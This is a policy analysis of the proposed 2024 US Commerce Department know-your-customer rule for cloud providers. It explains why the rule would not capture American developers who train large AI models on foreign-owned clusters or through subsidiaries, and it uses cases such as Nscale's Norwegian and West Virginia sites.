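# Why US cloud know-your-customer rules miss American developers who train AI abroad

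## What are cloud know-your-customer rules, and where do they stand?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its customers are. Banks have been subject to such rules for decades. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed one for cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who used the rented computing power to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The proposal has not become law.

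The proposal also has a gap that finalizing it would not close. Suppose a developer in California trains a new model on several thousand AI chips in Norway, rented from the Norwegian company that owns and runs them. The proposal would not require anyone to report the training to the US government, because it puts duties only on American providers and calls for reports only on foreign customers. An American provider in Virginia would not have to report the same training either, but it would have to check that the developer was American, which the proposal does not require of the Norwegian company.

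### Rented computers as a place to look

The rules concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents processors, storage or networking and installs its own choice of software, including the operating system, while the provider keeps the hardware running. With webmail or a hosted chatbot, by contrast, the customer uses a finished program. The proposed text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), covers both a share of a machine and a whole physical machine reserved for one customer, and it includes free trials. A customer can use any of these to host a shop's website, simulate the weather or train an AI model, and the provider may not know which.

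Commerce defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it over weeks or months, and no single machine can do this in a reasonable time. Developers therefore use a computing cluster, which consists of many machines full of AI chips, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on one job. Some developers own their clusters, while others rent access to one through a cloud company.

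Rented computing power is useful to a government that wants to know who is building which AI models, because a company other than the developer keeps records of it. A developer can write code and collect data without anyone outside noticing, but when it rents a cluster, the provider has a contract, payment records and a log of how many machines ran and for how long. The provider can see that someone has bought an enormous amount of computation, though not necessarily what the model will be able to do.

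Whether a cloud provider can tell who its customer is depends on what it asks. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed the rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The notice summarizes responses to Commerce's first questions on the subject, in which companies and others reported that American providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account. The usual minimum was an email address and a payment method. The BIS press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), compared the proposed duty to KYC requirements in other industries, which help companies spot fraud, theft and the financing or other facilitation of terrorism.

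The rules were prompted mainly by foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then moving to new servers before investigators caught up. Some bought through resellers abroad, which hold an account with an American provider and sell the capacity on. A reseller might keep no record of its customers' identities, so a court order served on the American provider could fail to identify the hacker. BIS added the further danger that a foreign actor might rent a cluster to train an AI model that helps automate attacks.

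Officials have since raised another concern about rented computing. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau pointed out that advanced American computing is becoming easier to use remotely through data centers in third countries. The rule it announced took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It works through chip licenses and does not change the cloud proposal.

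### How AI entered a rule about hackers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to propose, within 180 days, rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order built on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide powers over foreign transactions once they declare an emergency.

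The incoming Biden administration kept the order. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on security regulation, noted that it was not among the Trump orders the new president rejected. Commerce missed the July 18, 2021 deadline for a proposal. In September it published an advance notice, in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. The Department of Commerce (2021) accepted answers until October 25 in docket DOC-2021-0007, the public file it used again for the 2024 proposal.

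Twenty-one comments came in. Many commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of cloud products. Others asked for flexibility to match the checks to each customer's risk, and most expected substantial costs. A few doubted that the rules would work, arguing that capable hackers know how to get past identity checks. Commenters also raised privacy law, since a provider that collects identity documents from Europeans must comply with European data protection rules.

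Order 13984 also allows Commerce to restrict the accounts of foreign persons or whole jurisdictions tied to cyberattacks. Some commenters warned that the threat of such restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers headquartered outside the United States. They were worried about lost American business, but their objection came close to the Norwegian case, because an American developer can also switch to a provider that the rule does not bind.

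The project then went quiet for almost two years, until a draft proposal reached the White House for review on August 16, 2023. The proposal's entry in the government's regulatory agenda that fall, which Chemical Facility Security News quoted, covers identity checks, exemptions and restrictions on abusive accounts, but does not mention AI.

While the draft was under review, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. Two of its paragraphs concerned the cloud. One required Commerce to make American providers report foreign persons who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The other extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) describes the order as an additional step under the 2015 cyber emergency.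 This history explains much of the result, because the drafters added AI training to a nearly finished rule about foreign hackers on American servers instead of starting with how a government might learn of large training runs in general.

The White House cleared the combined draft on January 19, 2024. Commerce published it ten days later and took comments until April 29.

### What rested on which order

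The main requirement in the January 2024 proposal is that each American provider maintain a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, and record the IP addresses the customer used to access the account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce could exempt a provider that had a good enough program for deterring abuse.

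Reports on AI training would have been tied to particular transactions. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, the provider would have had 15 calendar days to file after the transaction or after learning of it. The report would have included the names of the foreign customer and the model, the number of computing operations, the dates of the run and the developer's cybersecurity practices. A foreign reseller would have sent the same information to its American supplier, which would have passed it on to Commerce.

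These duties came from different presidents, and only one of the two orders behind them survives.

| Part of the January 2024 proposal | Order behind it | Standing of the order |
|---|---|---|
| American providers verify foreign customers and keep records | 13984, section 1 | On the White House's March 2026 list, with no mark of revocation |
| Commerce restricts accounts tied to cyberattacks | 13984, section 2 | On the White House's March 2026 list, with no mark of revocation |
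| Providers report foreign customers' large training runs, including runs through resellers | 14110, section 4.2(c) | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| Foreign resellers verify their own foreign customers | 14110, section 4.2(d) | Revoked January 20, 2025 |

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on the first day of his second term. The best evidence that Order 13984 remained in force is a White House notice of March 24, 2026, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), in which the president extended the 2015 emergency for another year and listed the orders that had built on it. The list includes both orders and marks only Order 14110 as revoked.

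Revoking an order does not withdraw a proposed rule, but Commerce lost the presidential instruction behind the AI reports and the reseller checks. It might still try to save the reseller checks under Order 13984, which already calls for procedures to verify foreign sub-lessees of American cloud services and lets the department issue whatever rules the order's purposes require. The AI reports would be harder to justify under that order. Commerce would have to argue that a duty to report training runs is necessary to an order about identifying account holders and stopping cyberattacks, even though it took a second order to add that duty to the rule.

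### A proposal without an ending

At the end of 2024, the rule still seemed to be moving forward. The fall 2024 edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's periodic list of regulations its agencies are working on, placed the cloud proposal at the final rule stage, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). That label describes an agency's planned next step but does not commit the agency to taking it, and a new president took office three weeks into 2025.

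The proposal's status after that is harder to trace. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) omits it from the highlights of the spring 2025 agenda, but still lists the September 2024 proposal, which would require developers themselves to report to Commerce. The list's "Cloud Computing Products and Services" entry is part of a separate program on technology from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries, though it could easily be mistaken for the KYC rule.

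The 2026 agenda went online on July 3, 2026, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda*. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of Commerce's entries by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the cloud proposal among the rules due within a year, long-term projects, completed rules or withdrawn rules. The proposal is also not one of the three actions that BIS presented as its most important for fiscal year 2026. Those actions, described in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, concern AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones.

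None of this proves that Commerce has formally dropped the proposal, since the digests are selective and a rule can be left off a list of priorities while its docket stays open. But the digests do make it unlikely that anyone at the department is pushing to finish it. FR Tracker, a database of federal rulemakings, lists no final rule in its entry for the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal appears to be dormant, neither in force nor clearly abandoned.

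Because the rule is only proposed, it doesn't require American cloud providers to run customer identification programs or report foreign customers' training runs. Providers must still comply with sanctions and export controls, and Arnold & Porter pointed out that the government already expects companies to know their customers for those purposes. Those checks are meant to keep prohibited users off American services, and they don't require providers to report to Commerce each time someone trains a large model.

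If Commerce resumed work on the rule with only Order 13984 as its authority, the rule would most likely require identity checks on foreign customers but not the AI reports. The Norwegian company and the developer in California would still have no duties under it.

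## Which cloud rentals would the January 2024 proposal have covered?

Whether the January 2024 proposal covers a rental depends mainly on who sells the computing and who buys it. The proposed rules (15 CFR 7.300 to 7.310) define American sellers and foreign customers and list what the sellers would have to do. The size of the AI model matters only for the training-run report.

### Which sellers count as American

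Nearly all the duties fall on a "United States Infrastructure as a Service provider", meaning any US person that offers IaaS. A US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organized under US law, or anyone located in the United States. A company's foreign branches count as part of it, but Commerce's commentary on the proposal excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The Norwegian company that rents chips to a developer in California is incorporated in Norway and keeps its machines there, so it is not a US person and has no duties as a provider, no matter how many Americans it serves.

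Location can also bring a foreign company under the rule. The proposal defines a "person" as an individual or an entity, so a company formed in Britain could become a US person by being located in the United States. The proposal doesn't specify when a company counts as located there. Running a large data center in the country would presumably be enough, but it's less clear whether having only a sales office would be.

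The proposal would also have counted American companies that resell another American company's cloud as providers, though they could have adopted their supplier's identification program. Including resellers makes the number of affected businesses hard to estimate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports government estimates of about 25 core providers and an upper bound of almost 2,000 resellers whose services the rule might cover. The definition of IaaS is also broad enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI models.

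The identity checks also depend on the product, since they bind only American providers "of U.S. IaaS products". A product qualifies if a US person owns it or if it operates within US territory. Most American cloud companies already meet this condition. For example, an American company that rents out its own servers in Ireland still sells a US product because it owns the servers.

The condition is harder to apply when an American company leases machines abroad from a foreign owner and sells access to them. The company does not own the machines, but it arguably owns the service it sells, and the proposal defines an IaaS product as "a product or service". Commerce gave no example that settles the point. The duty to report training runs does not raise this problem, because it applies to "each U.S. IaaS provider" and does not mention US products.

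The proposal would have covered a rental only if both the product and the seller were American. Suppose a New York investor owned the chips in the Norwegian data center and the Norwegian company rented them out. The product would arguably be American-owned, but no US person would be offering it to customers, so nobody would have to check who those customers were.

### Which customers count as foreign

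An American provider would have to find out whether each potential customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. Beneficial owners are individuals who own at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, then under section 7.302(d) the account "will not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart". The training-run reporting requirement is in the same subpart, so the exemption covers it as well as the identity checks.

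When a customer claims to be American, the provider must use reasonable due diligence to verify the claim, and the release applies only after it has done so. An American cloud provider therefore checks an American customer at the start, and after that the proposal doesn't cover what the customer trains.

An American company's account would stay under the rule if one of the company's beneficial owners was not a US person. For example, if a French citizen living in Paris held 25 percent of a California company, the provider would have to verify that investor's identity and keep the records, even though the company itself is a US person. If the investor moved to San Francisco, they would become a US person by location, and the account would qualify for release from the rule. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner, so a released account could later come back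 under the rule.

Only individuals can be beneficial owners under this definition, so when a foreign company holds the 25 percent, the provider would have to look for the people who own or control that company. Commerce asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean, which suggests it had not decided how far providers would have to trace ownership and control.

### How the rule would reach foreign resellers

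Commerce planned to reach foreign resellers through the American companies that supply their cloud accounts. An American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own written identification program, with the same standards for collecting data, verifying customers and keeping records. If Commerce asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have to hand it over within ten days.

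The American provider would also have to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use. Section 7.303(e) would give the provider 30 calendar days to end the relationship once it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. The same deadline would apply if continuing to supply the reseller would raise the risk of malicious use. A separate provision would require the provider to suspend service to a reseller that kept failing to report training runs.

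These requirements would affect a foreign company only if it had an American cloud account that it could lose. The Norwegian company in the example buys its chips and runs them itself. Even if an American company designed the chips, buying them does not open an IaaS account, so the Norwegian company is not a reseller as the proposal defines the term. If it also resold capacity from an American cloud, it would need an identification program for that part of its business, but the proposal would still not cover customers of its own cluster.

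### What a covered provider would have to do

A foreign company would also have to tell the provider where it is organized, who its beneficial owners are and where it will use the service from. For any foreign customer, the payment details would include cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and the provider would log the IP address, date and time of each access. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

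The provider would then verify the customer and its beneficial owners before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, if they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew the customer's true identity. In its written program, the provider would have to state when it would refuse an account, whether a customer could use a restricted account while checks continued, and when it would close one. It would keep records for two years, including copies or descriptions of the documents it had relied on and an explanation of how it had resolved any discrepancies.

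Each year, the provider would certify its own program and those of its foreign resellers to Commerce. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the certification would include the number of IaaS customers, a list of foreign resellers and the number of foreign customers' accounts that the provider could not verify. The proposed text would also require the provider to describe the tools it uses to detect large training runs. That would give Commerce an idea of how well the provider could spot such a run, even in a year when it had none to report.

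The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that setting up a program would take each business about 274 hours and that updating and certifying it would take 91 hours a year. Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a large AI cluster contract, twice the value could be billions of dollars. Willful violations could lead to a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

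Commerce could exempt a provider with a good program against abuse from the identity checks, but the provider would still have to file the training-run report.

### When a training run would trigger a report

Section 7.308 would have required an American provider to report any transaction it knew of by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability that a transaction fit this description, and Commerce could infer knowledge if a provider willfully avoided the facts. A provider that leased thousands of AI chips to a foreign laboratory could not have avoided the reporting requirement by never asking what the chips were for.

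Four examples in the proposal show how widely Commerce meant the reporting requirement to apply. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a qualifying model.

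The other two examples involve an American company that agrees to train a model for a foreign client. In one, the planned model is too small to qualify, but changes during training make it large enough, and the transaction becomes reportable at that point. In the other, a third company owns the building that houses the machines, but the American company doing the training has to file the report. The example doesn't give the building's location. If the building were in Norway, the same logic would require an American company to report a training run abroad, provided the run was for a foreign client.

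A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report, as an American provider would, but it would report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict because the reseller's period can start when it learns of a run, while the supplier's starts with the transaction. A reseller that learned of a run two months after the transaction could report on time and still leave its supplier in breach. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, which the provider would have 15 days to answer.

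Each report would identify the foreign customer or beneficial owner in much the same detail as the identity checks. The provider would also give the size and dates of the training run, describe how the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which someone would need in order to copy the model), and list any security incidents in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. Another required item is "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", a garbled phrase that could refer to either the AI model or the type of chip.

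The proposal doesn't set a number of operations above which a training run becomes reportable. It relies partly on Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security. Any model would also count if it met technical conditions, which might include the amount of computing used in training. Commerce planned to publish these conditions later in interpretive rules and update them as the technology changed. Morrison Foerster warned that without narrow conditions the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whether or not it had anything to do with hacking. Companies commenting on the proposal in 2024 therefore couldn't tell how many reports they would have to file, although they could see what each report would contain.

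### Eight rentals compared

The table applies these provisions to companies with no corporate ties to one another. It assumes that the model is large enough to report and that each company's beneficial owners are citizens of its home country and live there, except in the last row.

| Rental | Identity duties | Training-run report |
|---|---|---|
| French developer rents from an American cloud in Virginia | Provider verifies the customer and keeps records | Provider files with Commerce |
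| American developer rents from the same American cloud | Provider confirms US status, then the account is free of the rule | None |
| French developer rents American cloud capacity through a Norwegian reseller | Reseller verifies the customer under its supplier's oversight | Reseller reports to its supplier, which files with Commerce |
| American developer rents through the same reseller | Reseller confirms US status | Probably none |
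| American developer rents a cluster in Norway from the Norwegian company that owns and runs it | None | None |
| French developer rents the same Norwegian cluster | None | None |
| American developer rents from a British company that runs a data center in the United States | Provider probably counts as a US person and confirms the developer's US status | None |
| American developer with a 25 percent owner living in France rents from an American cloud | Provider verifies the foreign owner and keeps records | Unclear |

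Two of the entries in the last column are uncertain. When an American developer rents through a Norwegian reseller, the developer's own account qualifies for release. But the reseller is a foreign person, and its purchase from the American cloud provider is a transaction that "could result" in a large training run, so section 7.308, read literally, might require the provider to report it. Commerce's examples don't cover this situation, and the report would name the reseller as the foreign customer, which doesn't seem to be what the drafters intended.

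The proposal left unclear whether a cloud provider would have had to report on the American developer with a French owner, and a final rule would have had to settle the question. The developer's account does not qualify for release, so the reporting section could apply to it. However, the developer is a US person and would be training the model for itself, which suggests that no report would be required. But the required contents of a report include the name of the "foreign beneficial owner of the customer", so the drafters may have expected some reports on companies like this one.

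The proposal would clearly not have covered the offshore run in the fifth row, for two separate reasons. The seller is neither an American provider nor a reseller of an American cloud, and the customer is an American company with American owners.

There would still be no report if only the developer's nationality or only the seller's were different. If the California developer were French, the Norwegian company would have no more duties than before (sixth row). If the seller were an American cloud provider, it would check the developer's status and then release the account (second row). Extending the rule to every cloud provider in the world would therefore not produce a report on the California developer. Commerce would also have to end the release for American customers and extend reporting to their training runs, because section 7.308 calls for reports only on transactions by, for or on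 behalf of a foreign person.

### What American developers are renting in 2026

Nscale, a British company that builds data centers for AI, has contracts that resemble several rows of the table. Its holding company is on the British company register, according to the Companies House entry *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*, so the holding company is not a US person by incorporation.

The closest match to the offshore run is Nscale's site near Narvik in northern Norway. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker had announced a data center in Norway with OpenAI as its anchor customer. Microsoft then signed a five-year, $6.2 billion agreement to rent some of the equipment there, and a joint venture would own the facility (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

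Accounts from 2026 disagree about who the customer is now. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, named OpenAI. Two days later, The Next Web (2026) named Microsoft. Both could be partly right, since the 2025 plans had room for both companies, but the public record doesn't show how much of the site each will use.

The proposal would apply differently depending on who supplies OpenAI's machines, but Commerce would receive no report in either case. If OpenAI rents from a joint venture organized outside the United States, the arrangement is almost exactly the Norwegian example. If Microsoft rents the machines and supplies them to OpenAI, OpenAI's immediate seller is American, so Microsoft would have to establish that OpenAI and any beneficial owners were US persons. The rule would then no longer apply to the account.

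If Microsoft instead rented Narvik capacity to a French developer for a large training run, it would have to report the run because it is an American provider. It would also have to verify the customer if a service that runs on a foreign owner's machines counts as an American product, which is unsettled.

None of this is evidence that an American company has already trained a large model at Narvik. Fenstad reported that the construction firm Hent had contracts for three buildings there, with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts and work due to finish in 2027. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reported that Nscale had only about 25,000 chips running across all its sites on August 31, 2026, out of 461,000 active or under contract.

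Nscale's largest contract with an American AI developer is for a site in the United States. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale up to about $44.6 billion for computing at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg* (2026) gave the capacity as about 460 megawatts and listed uses that include running Anthropic's Claude model over six years. Much of the work may therefore be serving users, which would not count as training.

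This contract resembles the table's case of a British company with an American data center. Neither Teknisk Ukeblad nor EconoTimes identifies which company in the Nscale group will run the site. An American company would be a US person by incorporation, and a British one would probably be a US person because of the site's location. Either way, the company would confirm Anthropic's status and have nothing to report. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the project still lacked financing in mid-November, so the campus may open late or in a different form.

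ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips from Nscale in Norway and accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales, according to a Financial Times report cited in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nscale's filing for its stock market listing did not name the customer. The January 2024 proposal was aimed mainly at foreign developers, but it would not have required Nscale to identify ByteDance to Commerce as long as the seller was a non-US company using its own machines.

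The seller is harder to identify in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to build AI infrastructure, beginning with a one-gigawatt data center on a planned five-gigawatt campus. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that the first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026. The war with Iran has prompted officials to reconsider how and where to build the rest, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

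Duties under the proposal would depend more on which company rented the machines to the customer than on who owned the building. If G42 rented its own machines directly to an American developer, nobody would have any duties. If an American cloud company operated machines on the campus and rented them out, it would have to report a foreign customer's large training run. An American customer with American owners would again qualify for release.

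## How do subsidiaries change who counts as American?

Large cloud providers and AI developers are usually groups of legally separate companies. The company that signs a rental contract may be in a different country from its parent company, and the January 2024 proposal mostly bases its rules on the signer.

An American company can open an office in Dublin as a branch or as a subsidiary. A branch is part of the company, so it signs contracts in the company's name and the company is liable for its debts. A subsidiary set up under Irish law owns its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, while the American parent owns the shares. The staff, building and machines might be identical either way, but under the proposal the branch is a US person and a subsidiary located in Ireland is not, even if the parent owns all of it.

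### Why Commerce left foreign subsidiaries out

Commerce took its definition of a US person from Executive Order 13984. In 2021 it asked the public how to interpret the term, and the commenters who answered argued against including American providers' foreign subsidiaries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, they reasoned that the order addressed threats from US IaaS products, not from products that foreign subsidiaries offer, so a rule covering the subsidiaries would go beyond the order. Commerce agreed, so its commentary excludes them.

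The argument is reasonable for a subsidiary that owns and runs machines in Ireland, because the service operates outside US territory and its direct owner is an Irish company. The argument is weaker when the American parent owns the machines and the subsidiary only sells access to them. That service is a US product, which is what the order was about, and only the seller is foreign. Commerce's commentary does not distinguish between the two cases.

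### When the subsidiary is the seller

Suppose an American developer rents a cluster from an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary, which owns the machines. The subsidiary has no duties, for the same reason that the Norwegian company has none. If the cloud company ran the same data center through a branch, it would have to confirm that the developer is American. In either case, Commerce would not receive a report on the training run.

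The exclusion makes more difference when the customer is foreign. If a French developer rented from the branch, the cloud company would have to verify the developer's identity and report a large training run, but it would have to do neither if the developer rented from the subsidiary. An American company could therefore exempt a foreign data center from the rule by transferring it to a local subsidiary. The proposal's definition of a "transaction" includes arrangements designed to evade Commerce's restrictions on accounts tied to cyberattacks, but it doesn't mention arrangements designed to avoid the identity checks.

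The result changes again if the American parent keeps the machines and the Irish subsidiary sells the capacity. The subsidiary is then a foreign person supplying an American company's service, which may make it a foreign reseller. To be one, it must hold an IaaS account, which the text in AGORA defines as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products", with records of the transactions. A written supply agreement between parent and subsidiary would probably qualify. A looser arrangement might not, such as one where the Irish staff sign up customers and the parent provides the computing. But the parent might then be offering the service itself, which would make it the provider.

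The subsidiary would have the same duties as any other foreign reseller, with its parent as the supplier. Some of these rules fit a corporate group badly. For example, if the subsidiary failed to fix a faulty identification program, the parent would have to stop supplying it, even though the parent owns the subsidiary and could simply tell it to fix the program.

The same subsidiary could have both kinds of business. If it owned one data center in Dublin and sold its parent's capacity in another, it would have to check the customers who used its parent's capacity but not those who used its own data center.

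### When the subsidiary is the customer

Suppose a California developer has an Irish subsidiary that rents a cluster in Virginia from an American cloud company. The proposal defines the customer as whoever contracts with the provider, so the customer is the Irish subsidiary, which is foreign, and the cloud company would have to report the training run if the model was large enough. If the California parent had signed the contract instead, and had only American owners, the cloud company would have had nothing to report, even though the engineers, chips and model could be the same.

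This is one of the few ways Commerce could have received a report on an American group's training run, and it is an unintended result of the definitions. The developer could avoid the report by having the parent sign, and might not even need to do that. According to the commentary, providers would not have to verify customers whose accounts were opened "by or on behalf of a U.S. person", and the subsidiary could argue that it was acting for its parent. The proposed text is stricter because it requires the customer itself to be a US person.

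The parent could also open the account and let the subsidiary use part of it. Under the commentary, the identity checks would apply again if a customer resold part of an American account to a foreign person. Commerce did not address whether charging a subsidiary for its share of the computing would count as a resale.

Subsidiaries can also widen the gap. If the Irish subsidiary rented from the Norwegian company, neither party to the contract would be a US person. Even a new rule requiring every US person to report its training runs abroad could miss the subsidiary's run, unless the rule also covered foreign companies that US persons control.

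### A Delaware company with a Chinese parent

A foreign group can also set up a subsidiary that counts as American. If a Chinese technology group forms a company in Delaware, that company is a US person because it is organized under the law of an American state. When it rents a cluster from an American cloud provider, the provider must still check the company's beneficial owners. But only individuals count as beneficial owners, and a large group may not have anyone who meets the test.

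Suppose the group's parent is a listed company in China. Its founder lives in Beijing and owns 20 percent of the shares, and no other individual owns more than 5 percent. The parent owns all of a holding company in Hong Kong, which owns 90 percent of the Delaware company. The Delaware company's American managers own the other 10 percent.

| Owner | Share of the Delaware company | Beneficial owner by the 25 percent test? |
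|---|---|---|
| Chinese parent, through Hong Kong | 100% × 90% = 90% | No, because it is not an individual |
| Hong Kong holding company | 90% | No, because it is not an individual |
| Founder in Beijing | 20% × 100% × 90% = 18% | No, because the share is below 25% |
| Largest other individual shareholder of the parent | 5% × 100% × 90% = 4.5% | No, because the share is below 25% |
| American managers | 10% together | No, because the share is below 25% |

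The provider could trace every share correctly and still find no foreign beneficial owner, even though a Chinese company owns 90 percent of its customer. With these holdings, the founder would need about 28 percent of the Chinese parent to reach the threshold for beneficial ownership.

Multiplying the stakes is an assumption, because the proposal does not specify how to count shares held through other companies. It covers individuals who own "or control" 25 percent. If the founder's shares carried enough extra votes to control the parent, he would arguably control the parent's whole 90 percent stake. The test is most likely to fail for a corporate group that no single person controls.

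Such a group could still fall under the other half of the definition, which covers anyone with "substantial control" over the customer. The parent's chief executive might qualify because they can replace the Delaware company's managers. But if "substantial control" meant only running the customer from day to day, the person who qualified would be a manager in the United States, who would be a US person by location. Commerce had not settled the question, so it was unclear whether the Delaware company would count as American.

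If the cloud company knew that its customer was training a model for the Chinese parent, it would seem to have to report the training run, because the parent is a foreign person. But the proposal also exempts verified American accounts, in two provisions that differ slightly. One covers an account "opened for use by that U.S. person", which may not describe an account that serves a parent in China, while the other has no such condition.

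The definitions work the same way for sellers. If a Chinese cloud company rented out computing through a Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary would be a US provider and would have to check its foreign customers. It would also have to tell Commerce how many foreign beneficial owners it had and where they were, but that requirement uses the same definition of beneficial owner, so it could miss the Chinese parent if its shares were widely held.

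### How other definitions would change the results

Other US rules also depend on who owns the company that signs. Some make an American parent responsible for what its foreign subsidiaries do, some give a subsidiary its parent's nationality, and some extend restrictions on an owner to the companies it owns. The table shows what would happen if Commerce had used each approach in its January 2024 proposal.

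| Approach | American developer rents from a US cloud's Irish subsidiary | American developer's Irish subsidiary rents from a US cloud | Chinese group's Delaware company rents from a US cloud | US cloud's Irish subsidiary sells its parent's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | No duties | Identity checks and a training-run report | May pass as American | Subsidiary may be a foreign reseller |
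| Outbound investment rules | US parent must see that the subsidiary checks the developer's status | No change | No change | US parent is responsible whether or not the subsidiary is a reseller |
| Iran and Cuba sanctions | Subsidiary must check the developer's status | No change | No change | Subsidiary has duties whether or not it is a reseller |
| Headquarters test for chips | Subsidiary counts as American and checks the developer's status | Customer counts as American, so the report disappears | Customer counts as Chinese, so the provider verifies it and reports its run | Subsidiary counts as an American provider |
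| 50 percent affiliates rule | No change | No change | Could change if the parent is on a US restricted list | No change |

None of these approaches would give the Norwegian company any duties, since it has no American parent.

### Making the American parent responsible

The outbound investment rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies, including AI. They also cover investments that Americans make through foreign companies they control. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) calls such a company a "controlled foreign entity" and defines it as a company organized abroad whose parent is a US person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 850.219* (2024) defines a parent as the holder of more than 50 percent of the voting interest or of the board's voting power. General partners, managing members, and investment advisers to pooled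 funds also count as parents.

Unlike the cloud proposal, these rules explain how to count ownership through a chain of companies. Suppose an American company owns 60 percent of a Dutch company, which owns 55 percent of an Irish one. Because the American company is the Dutch company's parent, Treasury attributes the full 55 percent to it, rather than the 33 percent that multiplying the shares would give. The Irish company is therefore a controlled foreign entity. If the American company owned only 40 percent of the Dutch one, Treasury would multiply the shares, and the resulting 22 percent would be too little to make the Irish company a controlled foreign entity. The same method would attribute the full 90 percent stake in the Delaware company to its Chinese parent, but Treasury uses it here only to find foreign companies with American parents.

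The American parent must notify Treasury of certain investments by its foreign subsidiary and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. The subsidiary does not become a US person. If Commerce had copied this approach, an American cloud company would have been responsible for the customer checks at its Irish subsidiary, but an American developer's Irish subsidiary would still have been a foreign customer.

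A president started this program by executive order in August 2023, without a new statute. Congress wrote it into law in December 2025. Treasury's proposal to implement that law, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), keeps existing definitions where the statute allows and is open for comment until December 7, 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the current program as covering US persons and the non-US entities they control. Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months but did not separate out those about subsidiaries' investments.

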